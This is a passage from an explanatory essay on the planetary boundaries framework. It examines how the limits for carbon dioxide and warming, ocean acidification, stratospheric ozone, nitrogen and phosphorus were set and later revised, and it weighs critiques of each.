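At 426 ppm, carbon dioxide is 76 percent of the way across the current zone of increasing risk, and would be 38 percent of the way across the original zone. The assessment classes climate change as high-risk, although carbon dioxide is still inside the current zone, because forcing is at about twice its high-risk line. If carbon dioxide keeps rising by 3 ppm a year, as it did between the last two editions, it will reach 450 ppm in about eight years.

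### Limits in degrees

Governments were converging in 2009 on a different limit, warming of no more than 2 °C above the pre-industrial temperature. Rockström and colleagues described it as a mixture of science, value judgements about which damage is acceptable, and political views about what was realistic given the warming already on its way. They did not consider what was realistic when they set their own limit. They thought that keeping to 350 ppm would very probably keep warming below 2 °C, and that serious risks remained even if governments kept to the 2 °C limit.

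The political limit later became stricter. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Earlier that year, a review by experts and negotiators under the United Nations climate convention had advised them to treat 2 °C as a "defence line" rather than a safe level of warming. Governments kept the 2 °C figure, but it now resembled the far edge of a zone of uncertainty more than a boundary.

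A temperature limit still has to cover many systems with different thresholds. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues, in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), reviewed the evidence for sixteen of them. They gave each one a lowest, a central and a highest estimate of the warming at which it tips into another state. These are some of their estimates:

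| System | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 0.8 °C | 1.5 °C | 3.0 °C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Abrupt thaw of northern permafrost | 1.0 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.3 °C |
| Amazon rainforest | 2.0 °C | 3.5 °C | 6.0 °C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 1.4 °C | 4.0 °C | 8.0 °C |

"Exceeding 1.5°C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points" (2022) calls a climate system's tipping "possible" once warming passes the lowest estimate of its threshold and "likely" once it passes the central estimate. Warming was about 1.1 °C when the paper was written, already within the estimated threshold ranges of five of the sixteen systems.

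Rockström and colleagues had meant their climate boundary to avoid every known threshold of this kind. Applied to this table, their rule would put the limit at 0.8 °C, the smallest of the minimum estimates. That is close to the "slightly less than 1 °C" they had matched to the forcing boundary thirteen years earlier. The agreement gives their number some support, but the support isn't independent, since Rockström and Timothy Lenton worked on both papers.

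A single boundary also can't capture all the information in the table. The Amazon and the Atlantic circulation have similar central estimates, but the evidence on the circulation is so poor that its range runs from 1.4 to 8 °C. If governments used only the lowest estimates, they would worry about the circulation sooner than about the forest. The wide range reflects how little is known, and by itself it doesn't make an early collapse likely.

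Lenton and colleagues updated several of these estimates in the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*. They lowered the central estimate for warm-water reefs from 1.5 to 1.2 °C and gave a range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. With warming at about 1.4 °C, they concluded that the reefs were already passing their tipping point. The upper end of the range fell and the lower end stayed the same, as with the carbon dioxide zone in 2015. They also judged that deforestation had lowered the start of the Amazon's risk range to about 1.5 °C, an example of pressure on one boundary shifting the safe level of another.

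In *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023), another group led by Rockström, with the social scientist Joyeeta Gupta, based its limit on the likelihood of triggering tipping points. They judged this likelihood to be moderate above 1.0 °C of warming, high above 1.5 °C and very high above 2.0 °C. They set the "safe" boundary at 1.5 °C to avoid a high likelihood of triggering several tipping points. This standard is looser than the 2009 rule because it accepts a moderate likelihood. The group noted that 350 ppm corresponds to 1 °C, not 1.5 °C.

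"Safe and Just Earth System Boundaries" also considers the harm people would suffer before any ice sheet collapsed. At 1.0 °C of warming, tens of millions of people are exposed to dangerous combinations of heat and humidity, and the number rises steeply by 1.5 °C. The paper therefore sets a "just" boundary at or below 1.0 °C, stricter than the safe one. A better estimate of where the ice sheets tip would not change this limit, because it does not depend on any tipping threshold. It does depend on a judgment about how many people may be harmed, which no climate model can settle. The likelihood levels behind the safe boundary are still easier to debate than the 2009 boundary, because a government can see that 1.5 °C means accepting a moderate likelihood of tipping and can say whether it agrees.

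### Allen's objection

Myles Allen, a climate physicist at Oxford, argued in *Tangible targets are critical*, a commentary published soon after the framework in 2009, that a cap on long-term carbon dioxide concentrations distracts from the more immediate task of limiting warming to 2 °C. He said people need to do the same things in the next few decades whatever concentration they want several centuries from now.

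He proposed limiting total carbon dioxide emissions instead. When people stop adding carbon dioxide, the oceans go on absorbing some of what is in the air, and the temperature stays roughly level. Peak warming therefore depends mainly on total emissions and hardly at all on their timing. Allen and colleagues had estimated earlier that year that emitting a trillion tonnes of carbon would most likely cause a peak warming of 2 °C. People had already emitted about half that amount. A limit on total emissions can be divided among countries and counted down year by year, which is hard to do with a concentration limit that the world has already exceeded.

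The 2009 paper already contained much of a reply. Rockström and colleagues did not accept 2 °C as safe, and they also cared about slow feedbacks, which depend on how long the extra heat stays in the system. A budget that caps peak warming leaves open whether the temperature must come down afterwards, and an ice sheet could melt over several thousand years if the temperature stays at its peak. Allen's number is the amount of carbon dioxide that governments may still emit, while 350 ppm is the concentration the atmosphere should eventually return to. For decisions in 2009 Allen's was more useful, and the IPCC later made emissions budgets central to its advice.

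However, the budget looked large partly because it used a central estimate. Allen and colleagues gave a 5 to 95 percent range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C for the warming from a trillion tonnes. Since warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, a 95 percent chance of staying below 2 °C would have required stopping at about half a trillion tonnes, or 2/3.9 of the total. People had emitted roughly that much by 2009, so a cautious reading of Allen's figures also gives a limit that had just about been reached.

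### What a limit can do once people have passed it

By 2009, carbon dioxide had already passed 350 ppm, so the limit could serve as a level to return to but not as a ceiling to stay under. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had already named a campaign group, 350.org, after Hansen's figure, and its members asked governments to lower carbon dioxide as well as slow its rise. The *Planetary Health Check* (2026), the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's yearly assessment, makes the same demand for all seven transgressed boundaries, stating that "we must bring the planet back" inside them.

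Carbon dioxide exceeded the boundary by 37 ppm in 2009 and exceeds it by 76 ppm now. One part per million is about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the excess is nearly 600 billion tonnes, or about 14 years of human emissions at today's rate. The oceans would slowly absorb part of it if people stopped emitting. Removing the excess quickly would mean taking out more than this amount, because the oceans and land would release some of the carbon dioxide they had absorbed.

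The planetary boundaries framework never set a deadline for returning to 350 ppm, because nobody could say how long the planet tolerates an overshoot. Governments can therefore agree with the limit and postpone the return. Hansen's group warned that the overshoot might set off irreversible changes if it were not brief, but they did not define "brief". Proposals to cap AI training have a similar gap if existing models are already above the ceiling.

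Paul Ritchie and colleagues showed mathematically in 2019 that a simple system can pass its threshold and still recover if it returns soon enough. For small overshoots, the size of the overshoot multiplied by the square of its duration must stay below a constant that depends on the system. If an ice sheet could withstand an overshoot of 0.4 °C for 50 years, it could withstand 0.1 °C for 100. Duration therefore matters more than size, and a slow system has a larger constant than a fast one. Corals can die within about a decade of crossing their threshold, while Greenland's ice would take thousands of years to melt.

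Governments can't get a deadline from this rule, because the time limit runs from when the threshold is crossed and they know only the boundary. They may not have crossed the real threshold yet, or they may have crossed it decades ago. Nico Wunderling and colleagues (2023) therefore ran a simplified model of four linked systems, including the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon, many times with different assumptions about where the thresholds lie. Temporary overshoots raised the risk of tipping by up to 72 percent compared with paths that reached the same final temperature without overshooting. The model is too simple for that figure to be a forecast, but Wunderling's group concluded more generally that avoiding the worst risks requires both keeping any overshoot small and ending at a temperature no higher than today's.

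## Ocean acidification and the ozone layer

Carbon dioxide would harm the oceans even if it trapped no heat. Seawater absorbs about a quarter of what people emit, and the dissolved gas forms carbonic acid. Chemists understand this reaction much better than geologists understand ancient ice sheets, and they can state the point at which an unprotected shell starts to dissolve. Rockström and colleagues still had to decide how far from that point to set the limit.

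### The point at which shells dissolve

Carbonic acid releases hydrogen ions, which bind to carbonate and leave less of it for other uses. Corals, clams and many plankton need carbonate, along with calcium, to build their shells and skeletons. Many of them build with aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate about 50 percent more soluble than calcite, the other common form. Chemists measure whether seawater will dissolve it with the aragonite saturation state, written Ω:

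Ω = (calcium × carbonate in the water) / (calcium × carbonate at which aragonite neither grows nor dissolves)

When the aragonite saturation state (Ω) is below 1, seawater dissolves any aragonite that animals cannot protect. Above 1 the mineral is stable, but animals spend more energy building it as Ω drops. Calcium in seawater hardly changes, so Ω falls roughly in proportion to carbonate. Rockström and colleagues reported that surface carbonate had fallen by 16 percent since pre-industrial times and average Ω had fallen from 3.44 to 2.9. By their estimate, the ocean had never acidified even a hundredth as fast in the previous 20 million years.

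Ω varies widely around the global average because cold water holds more carbon dioxide. It is mostly between 3.3 and 4.0 in the tropics and between 1 and 2 near the poles. If carbon dioxide doubled, the global average would still be 2.29, but large parts of the Southern and Arctic Oceans could fall below 1 as early as 2030 to 2060. A limit of 1 on the global average would therefore be reached far too late to protect polar waters.

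### Why 80 percent

Rockström and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to decide how far above 1 the average should stay. In experiments, some organisms built shell 10 to 60 percent more slowly at doubled carbon dioxide. Coral researchers considered reef conditions marginal when Ω was between 3 and 3.5, and extremely marginal below 3. Models projected when polar surface waters would approach 1. Rockström and colleagues proposed keeping the average at or above 80 percent of 3.44, which is 2.75, with a zone of uncertainty reaching down to 70 percent, or 2.41. None of the findings points to 80 percent by itself, and they call it a "subjective value". They chose it mainly to keep polar surface waters above 1 and conditions adequate for most coral systems.

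The paper's figures imply that a world that respected the climate boundary of 350 ppm would also meet the ocean boundary. If Ω falls by the same amount each time carbon dioxide rises by a given percentage, the figures for 280 and 560 ppm give an Ω of 2.90 at 387 ppm, which matches the 2009 value. On the same curve, the ocean boundary of 2.75 corresponds to about 424 ppm and the far edge of the zone to about 520 ppm. At 350 ppm, Ω would be only 11 percent below its value at 280 ppm. The ocean boundary would matter on its own if, for example, governments cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight and let carbon dioxide keep rising.

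### How the ocean came to be past its boundary

In the 2023 revision, Richardson and colleagues estimated the average Ω at 2.8, a fall of 19 percent, which put the ocean just inside the boundary. The first yearly assessment also placed it inside, and Mongabay's *Inaugural planetary health check finds ocean acidification on the brink* (2024) reported that the boundary might be crossed within years. It was judged to have been crossed the following September, after researchers had changed the baseline, though the ocean's chemistry had changed little in the meantime.

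Findlay, Feely and colleagues (2025), in *Ocean Acidification*, noticed that the 2009 paper gave no reference for the pre-industrial value of 3.44. They believe it came from an older generation of climate models that assumed 280 ppm of carbon dioxide. They instead used a newer reconstruction by their co-author Li-Qing Jiang, which combines models with observations. It gives 3.57 for 1750 and 3.44 for 1850. The value fell because carbon dioxide rose between those dates, from about 276 to 289 ppm in the ice cores.

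They took the whole range as the baseline, which put the boundary at 2.80 ± 0.05. They estimated the present ocean at 2.90 ± 0.06, further from the boundary than in Richardson's estimate, which used older data. The value had fallen 17.3 percent since pre-industrial times, with an error of 5.0 percentage points. They gave the 20 percent line an error of 5.3 points and concluded that the ocean had entered the boundary's "uncertainty range" by 2020.

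That is a weaker claim than their subtitle, "Another Planetary Boundary Crossed". If the error of 5.0 points is one standard deviation of a bell curve, the chance that the ocean had lost more than 20 percent is about three in ten. Counting entry into an error band as a crossing also has the odd effect that worse data make the crossing come sooner. Model results differ most for the Arctic, where the band extends 13 points on each side, so a loss of only 7 percent would already fall within it. Staff at Jiang's institute, ESSIC, dropped the qualification in *Oceans Are Becoming Too Acidic and Have Crossed a Dangerous Threshold*, which states that the ocean crossed the boundary in 2020 and calls the boundary a threshold in its title.

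PIK officially declared the boundary crossed in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries now breached* (2025), its press release for the second yearly assessment, *Planetary Health Check 2025*. The assessment used only the 1750 value of 3.57, which puts the boundary, at 80 percent, at 2.86. A separate dataset based on observations gave an average of 2.84 for 2024, which is 0.02 past the boundary.

The choice of baseline decides the result, as does the choice of dataset:

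| Pre-industrial Ω | Boundary (80%) | Fall if Ω is now 2.90 (Findlay and colleagues) | Fall if Ω is now 2.84 (Potsdam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.44 (1850) | 2.75 | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| 3.505 (midpoint) | 2.80 | 17.3% | 19.0% |
| 3.57 (1750) | 2.86 | 18.8% | **20.4%** |

Only one of the six combinations puts the ocean's decline past 20 percent. Because the present value is 2.84, any baseline below 3.55 would have kept the ocean within the boundary.

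The Potsdam scientists say 3.57 reflects a better understanding of the pre-industrial ocean, but part of the change comes from the choice of year. The same reconstruction gives 3.44 for 1850, which is the figure they replaced. There are good reasons to prefer 1750, since people were already burning coal and clearing forest by 1850, and climate scientists usually measure the extra energy the Earth traps relative to 1750 too. However, Findlay and colleagues chose the 1750 value only where they needed a single precautionary number, and they cite ice-core researchers who thought natural carbon dioxide levels had varied too much to define one pre-industrial level. The assessment also cites their paper as independent support, but that support is weaker than it sounds because the two share the baseline and Findlay was one of the assessment's reviewers.

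Findlay (2026) has since written that boundaries must reflect the latest science if society is to act on them, which is a fair defence of updating a baseline.

Ω has been falling by about 0.1 per decade. At that rate, it would drop from 2.84 in 2024 to the old boundary of 2.75 in about 2033, so the choice of baseline changes the date of the crossing by less than ten years.

The far edge of the zone has moved much more. The 2009 scheme set it at 70 percent of the pre-industrial value, or 2.50 on the new baseline. The 2025 assessment puts this high-risk line at 2.75, which was the edge of safety by the 2009 numbers.

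### Whether a 20 percent fall is safe

A global percentage also fits badly with the two aims behind it. Findlay and colleagues estimated that the Arctic Ocean had lost 26 percent by 2020, with an error of 15 points. The northern Pacific and the Southern Ocean had lost about 22 percent, the northern Atlantic 20 percent, and the tropical oceans 16 or 17 percent. At a depth of 200 metres, 61 percent of the ocean had passed the 20 percent line, compared with about 40 percent at the surface.

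The tropics are therefore inside the boundary, but average Ω there has dropped below 3.5, the level at which conditions for reefs become marginal. The polar oceans are outside it, with annual average Ω still above 1, at 1.49 in the Arctic and 1.77 in the Southern Ocean. However, about 21 percent of the Arctic surface had an Ω below 1 by 2020, up from 5 percent before industrialization.

Findlay's group calculated how far the global average could fall before each aim failed. The limit was about 15 percent, with an error of 9 points, for keeping the tropical average above 3.5, and 14 percent for keeping the corrosive share of the Arctic surface to a tenth. By its own two aims, the 2009 boundary should have been nearer 85 percent than 80. Every combination in the table above shows a fall of more than 15 percent, so a boundary at 85 percent would have been crossed whichever baseline was used.

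They also looked at how much habitat each animal loses. They compared harmful levels of Ω from laboratory and field studies with the conditions in which the animals have been found, counting the lowest tenth as extreme. Pteropods, small drifting snails that matter to polar food webs, show mild shell damage below an Ω of 1.5 and severe damage below 1.2.

| Animals and region | Harmful below | Habitat affected, pre-industrial | At a 10% fall | At a 20% fall | In 2020 |
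|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water corals, low latitudes | 3.5 | 11% | 28% | 67% | 54% |
| Pteropods, polar, mild damage | 1.5 | 19% | 57% | 76% | 80% |
| Pteropods, polar, severe damage | 1.2 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 16% |
| Oysters and mussels, coasts | 1.8 | 6% | 11% | 16% | 19% |

The losses grow at every step, and these figures give no particular reason to set the boundary at 20 percent. Findlay and colleagues proposed a 10 percent fall instead, as the lower end of a zone of increasing risk. This boundary protects more, but it is still a judgement. Even at 10 percent, more than half of the polar pteropods' habitat would be mildly corrosive, and the group concedes that any choice of a safe share of corrosive water is subjective. The sea first passed the 10 percent line in the 1980s, when the air held about 345 ppm of carbon dioxide, almost exactly the climate boundary that Rockström and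 colleagues had derived from ice sheets.

There is also less evidence of harm in the wild than the table suggests. Findlay and colleagues know of only one case in which episodes of acidified water have killed off populations, that of Pacific oyster larvae on the west coast of North America, where hatcheries suffered when acidic deep water welled up. The levels for other animals mark where damage may begin but do not show that populations collapse there, and some populations may adapt.

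Peter Brewer, an ocean chemist, raised a more basic objection in *Consider all consequences*, a commentary published alongside the framework in 2009. He argued that a single chemical measure doesn't capture everything acidification does to the sea, and that its other effects may need their own boundaries. Findlay and colleagues partly agree, noting that some processes, such as plankton growth, respond directly to carbon dioxide or acidity, and that warming and oxygen loss affect the same animals at the same time. They suggest it may make more sense to set the limit on carbon dioxide, which drives all the chemical changes. That would also remove the baseline problem, because people can measure today's carbon dioxide precisely and compare it with a fixed number without estimating what the sea was like in 1750.

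Brewer also asked whether a list of environmental limits is useful without serious plans for meeting them. Governments had a plan for the ozone layer two decades before Rockström's group proposed the limit.

### The ozone hole and a limit set somewhere else

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that damages skin, eyes, crops and plankton. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine there and slowly thin the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a much more abrupt change, a deep loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring. Clouds form in the very cold polar stratosphere in winter, and chlorine on their particles changes into forms that destroy ozone quickly when the sun returns. Once there was enough chlorine, ozone in the lower stratosphere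 over Antarctica almost disappeared each spring. Rockström and colleagues call the Antarctic ozone hole a textbook example of a threshold that people crossed without expecting it.

They nevertheless put the boundary on ozone outside the polar regions. One reason was that an ozone hole forms only when chlorine is combined with enough cold, water vapour and in some cases nitric acid, conditions that people affect mostly indirectly. The other was that a polar hole has local effects, whereas a thinner ozone layer over the rest of the world would harm far more people and ecosystems.

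They found no clear threshold for ozone outside the polar regions, which lack the cold clouds that make the Antarctic losses abrupt. Instead, harm grows as the layer thins, with each 1 percent of ozone lost letting through slightly over 1 percent more skin-burning ultraviolet. They set the boundary at a loss of less than 5 percent at any latitude, compared with 1964–1980, with a zone of uncertainty from 5 to 10 percent, and wrote that placing it was necessarily more uncertain than placing the ocean boundary. In their summary table, they describe the threshold as "well established". This is true of the Antarctic hole, but the limit in the same row applies to a different quantity.

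Molina, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on CFCs, commented on the boundary in *Identifying abrupt change* (2009). He thought 5 percent was a reasonable limit on the loss people should accept, but that it did not mark a tipping point.

The drawback of this choice is that the control variable can be in the safe zone while the known threshold stays crossed. Today the boundary is intact, but a hole still opens over Antarctica every year. Rockström and colleagues also mentioned a danger that their limit would not reveal in advance. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, and if that produced more polar clouds in the Arctic, holes could open over the northern continents. A limit on chlorine in the stratosphere would have been closer to the threshold, and scientists already use the level of about 1980, before the hole became obvious, as their benchmark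 for recovery. But that limit would have had to allow for a colder stratosphere, which was part of the reason for not basing the boundary on the hole.

### The treaty that came first

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 22 years before the framework appeared. The protocol limits the production and use of named chemicals, but contains no figure for tolerable ozone loss. It at first required halving CFCs over about a decade, and the parties later tightened this to a full phase-out as the evidence grew and substitutes became available. Governments had agreed on how much of each chemical a country could make, which is easier to check than an ozone boundary, although Rockström and colleagues wrote that the boundary's position was "implicitly agreed and respected".

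By 2005 the concentration of ozone-depleting gases in the lower atmosphere was 8 to 9 percent below its peak of the early 1990s, and ozone between 60° south and 60° north had stopped declining. The global average in 2025 was 285 to 286 Dobson units, according to the executive summary of that year's assessment, against a boundary of about 277. (At sea-level pressure and 0 °C, 290 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer 2.9 millimetres thick.) The average is about 1.5 percent below the 290 units used as the pre-industrial level in the 2009 paper, so people have used roughly a third of the 5 percent allowance. The choice of baseline matters much less here than for the ocean, because the ozone layer is well within both the boundary the Potsdam scientists use and the slightly lower one of 275.5 units, which is 5 percent below 290.

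Ozone was still within its boundary in 2026, and Live Science's *'We're rapidly running out of time'* (2026) reports no significant changes to boundaries in that year's assessment. According to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026), ozone and aerosols are the only two processes that have improved over the past decade. Ozone is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades in the air. In their 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific advisers expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

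The Potsdam scientists point to rocket launches and debris burning up as it falls from orbit as new pressures that could slow the ozone layer's recovery. They also list nitrous oxide among the main causes of ozone depletion. The Montreal Protocol does not control nitrous oxide, and most human emissions of it come from nitrogen fertiliser and manure.

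## Nitrogen and phosphorus

Nitrous oxide is only one way nitrogen from farms does harm. Rain washes much of the rest into rivers and coastal seas, where it feeds algae. When the algae die, bacteria use up the oxygen in the water as they break them down. Phosphorus fertiliser has the same effect, especially in lakes. But crops can't grow without these two nutrients, so governments can't phase them out as they did CFCs, and too strict a limit on fertiliser would leave people hungry.

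Plants can't use nitrogen gas, which makes up most of the air, until it is "fixed", or converted into a reactive form. Some bacteria do this naturally, and factories do it to make fertiliser. Rockström and colleagues estimated that people fixed about 150 million tonnes of nitrogen a year: 80 million in factories, 40 million by growing legumes such as soybeans, 20 million by burning fossil fuels and 10 million by burning vegetation. Because nitrogen is a slow variable, they had no global danger point from which to set a safe distance. They treated human fixation as "a giant valve" and proposed limiting the flow to about 35 million tonnes a year, but stressed that this was "a first guess only".

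### A quarter of what?

The 2009 paper describes the 35 million tonnes in two ways. In the text, it is about 25 percent of the amount that people fixed at the time. In the summary table, it is about 25 percent of the amount that ecosystems on land fix naturally, with a zone of uncertainty from 25 to 35 percent. Both descriptions imply a total of 140 million tonnes, but the human sources in the paper add up to 150 million tonnes, or 120 million counting only factories and legumes, the only sources the boundary covers. A quarter of human fixation is then 37.5 or 30 million tonnes. The two descriptions could be taken for the same number because human and natural fixation seemed to be about equal.

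A limit set at a quarter of current human fixation rises as pollution grows, and at today's 165 million tonnes it would be 41 million. A limit set at a quarter of natural fixation fits the Holocene baseline better, but natural fixation is hard to measure. In 2013 the ecologist Peter Vitousek and colleagues estimated that ecosystems on land fixed only about 58 million tonnes a year before industrialization, which would put the limit below 15 million. Neither version includes a reason for treating a quarter as safe and a half as unsafe.

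Later writers who gave a basis for the number mostly followed the text, as the short version in *Nature* had done. Others repeated the number without its derivation. Biermann reported in 2012 that people removed 121 million tonnes of nitrogen a year from the air, against a "safe rate" of 35 million, and wrote that humankind had pushed the Earth system past tipping points in nitrogen, climate and biodiversity. The 35 million figure had been a first guess, made three years earlier, for a process with no known global threshold. The environmental law blog Legal Planet had warned in *How useful are "planetary boundaries"?* (2009) that readers could easily pick up the framework's numbers without the uncertainty around them.

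### Working back from polluted water

In *Assessing planetary and regional nitrogen boundaries related to food security* (2013), Wim de Vries, an environmental scientist at Wageningen in the Netherlands, and three colleagues replaced the guessed nitrogen boundary with a calculated one. They started from the concentrations at which nitrogen does harm and worked back to the amount of nitrogen people could fix without reaching them, much as European regulators do with critical loads.

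They first chose several kinds of harm, such as ammonia in the air, nitrate in groundwater that people drink, and nitrogen in rivers and lakes, and set a critical limit for each. Then they estimated how far each region's nitrogen losses to the environment would have to fall to meet each limit, and converted the permitted losses into a permitted amount of fixation. Suppose the rivers of one region contain 4 milligrams of nitrogen per litre and the limit is 1 milligram. If concentrations are proportional to losses, and losses to fixation, farmers there would have to cut fixation by three quarters to meet the limit.

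Steffen and colleagues took their 2015 boundary of 62 million tonnes a year from this work, using the limit for rivers and lakes and the strictest water quality standard, 1 milligram per litre. The upper end of the new zone, 82 million tonnes, corresponds to a looser standard of roughly 2.5 milligrams per litre. The zone therefore mostly reflects disagreement about how clean water should be, but readers can now check the basis for the number.

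De Vries and his colleagues also asked how much nitrogen people need, given the size of the population, the recommended diet and the share of fixed nitrogen that ends up in food. By a rough calculation, an adult needs about 50 grams of protein a day, which contains about 8 grams of nitrogen, or 2.9 kilograms a year. Nine billion people would have to eat 26 million tonnes of nitrogen a year. That is three quarters of all the nitrogen people could fix under the 2009 limit and 42 percent under the 2015 limit. Today the recommended intake of the whole population is about 15 percent of what people fix. Crops also draw on nitrogen that nature supplies, which eases the constraint, but the 2009 limit still left very little room for waste. De Vries and his colleagues concluded that it was too low to feed the world and lower than was needed to prevent most of the environmental harms.

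This is in tension with how the framework's developers described their method. Rockström, the lead author, wrote in *Addressing some key misconceptions* (2012), a reply to critics, that the boundaries did not depend on assumptions about how much food a population needs, and that the concept was "void of policy assumptions". Strictly, this still holds for the figure of 62 million tonnes, which comes from water quality alone. But the need for food was one of two reasons de Vries's group rejected the old number. Kahiluoto (2014), an agricultural scientist in Finland, called food security a critical social complement to the ecological limits. Schulte-Uebbing went further in *Managing nitrogen to keep food production within environmental limits*, a doctoral thesis from Wageningen, arguing that researchers should build the global limit by adding up regional ones that leave room to grow as much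 food as the environment allows.

The 2015 revision raised the nitrogen boundary by more than three quarters, to 62 million tonnes a year, which is above the upper end of the old zone, about 49 million tonnes. The framework's developers had expected the opposite. In *How defining planetary boundaries can transform our approach to growth* (2011), Steffen, Rockström and the economist Robert Costanza predicted that further research might lower the nitrogen and phosphorus boundaries, because many rivers and estuaries were already past critical levels. A world that fixed 62 million tonnes a year would have been beyond the entire zone in 2009 but exactly at the safe limit in 2015. The first zone was much too narrow for what its developers knew, since it spanned only 14 million tonnes and they had called the boundary a guess.

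A global total also doesn't show where nitrogen is used. Farmers in much of Africa need more fertiliser, while many in Europe and China use too much. In a Q&A published with the 2015 revision, co-author Sarah Cornell agreed that African farms generally need more nitrogen, but said the world would most likely still exceed the limit even if farmers distributed fertiliser in the best possible way. Schulte-Uebbing, Beusen and colleagues (2022), in *From planetary to regional boundaries for agricultural nitrogen pollution*, later calculated regional limits on the nitrogen surplus, which is the nitrogen that farmers apply but crops don't take up. Together these allowed a surplus of 43 million tonnes a year worldwide, compared with an actual surplus of 119 million in 2010. The global limit rose to 57 million tonnes when regions with clean water were allowed to increase their surplus to raise poor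 harvests.

### Phosphorus and a danger a thousand years away

For phosphorus, Rockström and colleagues had a candidate for a global threshold. Several times in the distant past, much of the deep ocean lost its oxygen. Phosphorus may have driven these oceanic anoxic events, some of which may explain mass extinctions of marine life. When more phosphorus reaches the sea, more plankton grows and decays, which uses up oxygen. Sediments without oxygen then release phosphorus they would otherwise have kept, which feeds more plankton. In a model that Itsuki Handoh and Timothy Lenton published in 2003, a sustained 20 percent rise in the natural inflow of phosphorus could have started such an event.

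Rockström and colleagues put the natural inflow at about 1.1 million tonnes a year, so a 20 percent rise is about 225,000 tonnes. People were already adding about 9 million tonnes a year, 40 times that rise, so humanity had apparently passed this threshold long before 2009. Yet the paper set the boundary at ten times the natural inflow, about 11 million tonnes, and described that as slightly higher than the level at the time.

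The deep ocean holds so much phosphorus that people would need about 10,000 years to double it, and a human-made anoxic event should still be more than 1,000 years away. When Rockström and colleagues modeled a tenfold phosphorus inflow for 1,000 years, the share of the ocean without oxygen rose from 14 to 22 percent. They thought people could not sustain that inflow for longer, because known phosphate rock contained at most about 20 billion tonnes of phosphorus. The oxygen-free share kept rising for another 1,000 years after the inflow stopped, but the ocean as a whole did not tip into an anoxic state.

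The phosphorus boundary sits at the safe end of a zone that runs from 10 to 100 times the natural inflow, but it is hard to say what that zone represents. If it is meant to contain the inflow that can start an anoxic event, given enough time, it should begin near 1.2 times. If it is meant to contain the inflow that would start one before the phosphate rock runs out, ten times is tolerable in the model run, but the paper reports no runs above that. The upper edge has no clear meaning either. A hundred times the natural inflow would be 110 million tonnes a year, more than five times the amount of phosphorus people mined annually, and would use up the known rock in less than two centuries.

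A long delay can justify a higher limit. The danger depends on the total phosphorus that builds up in the sea, so people can exceed the critical inflow for a while without reaching the critical amount. But this argument depends on phosphate rock being scarce. If miners found several times as much, the same boundary would no longer be safe. As with land ice, any warning signs would come far too late.

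The climate boundary, by contrast, counts the slow melting of the ice sheets in full. The supply of fossil fuels could justify this difference, because Ricarda Winkelmann and colleagues showed in 2015 that people have enough coal, oil and gas to melt the Antarctic ice sheet completely. Without such an argument, people could use the slowness of a harm to justify almost any limit.

Rockström and colleagues also expected the chosen inflow to cause major changes in some regions in the meantime, including widespread loss of oxygen in some coastal and shelf seas. They conceded that the problem was "partly one of defining what is deleterious".

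### A second limit for lakes and rivers

Phosphorus harms fresh water long before it harms the open ocean. In an interview with the Canadian magazine University Affairs, the ecologist Elena Bennett said that the earlier boundary had considered only the effects on the sea. She and the lake scientist Stephen Carpenter had calculated boundaries for fresh water in *Reconsideration of the planetary boundary for phosphorus* (2011). They used two water-quality targets, 24 milligrams of phosphorus per cubic metre, which is typical for lakes and reservoirs, and 160 milligrams, roughly the concentration in the world's rivers before industrialization. For each target, they calculated limits on how much phosphorus could enter fresh water, enter the soil, and be held in the soil. Conditions at the time exceeded all of these limits.

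*Boundary issues*, a commentary in the same journal, called phosphorus one of the more controversial boundaries but said there were defensible reasons to base it on the sea. Rockström accepted the criticism in his 2012 reply, writing that there was both a marine and a terrestrial boundary. The reply also listed phosphorus twice, among the four processes with strong evidence of tipping points and among the slow variables.

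In 2015 Steffen and colleagues kept the ocean limit and added a second one of 6.2 million tonnes a year for mined phosphorus that farmers spread on cropland, which is about 4 kilograms per hectare. They called this a regional boundary, although it is a worldwide total. These are the successive values, in million tonnes a year:

| | 2009 | 2015 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fixed for farming: limit (far edge) | 35 (49) | 62 (82) | 62 (82) | 62 (82) |
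| Nitrogen fixed for farming: actual | 120 | 150 | 190 | 165 |
| Phosphorus reaching the sea: limit (far edge) | 11 (110) | 11 (100) | 11 (100) | not listed |
| Phosphorus reaching the sea: actual | 9 | 22 | 22.6 | not listed |
| Mined phosphorus on cropland: limit (far edge) | none | 6.2 (11.2) | 6.2 (11.2) | 6.2 (11.2) |
| Mined phosphorus on cropland: actual | none | 14 | 17.5 | 18.2 |

The 2023 column gives the values that Richardson and colleagues used, and the last column is from the summary of the *Planetary Health Check 2025*. The summary no longer lists the ocean limit among its 13 control variables. It describes pressure on every transgressed boundary as increasing, but its nitrogen figure is 25 million tonnes lower than the 2023 figure. Farmers did not cut their use by nearly that much in two years, so most of the drop probably reflects a different counting method.

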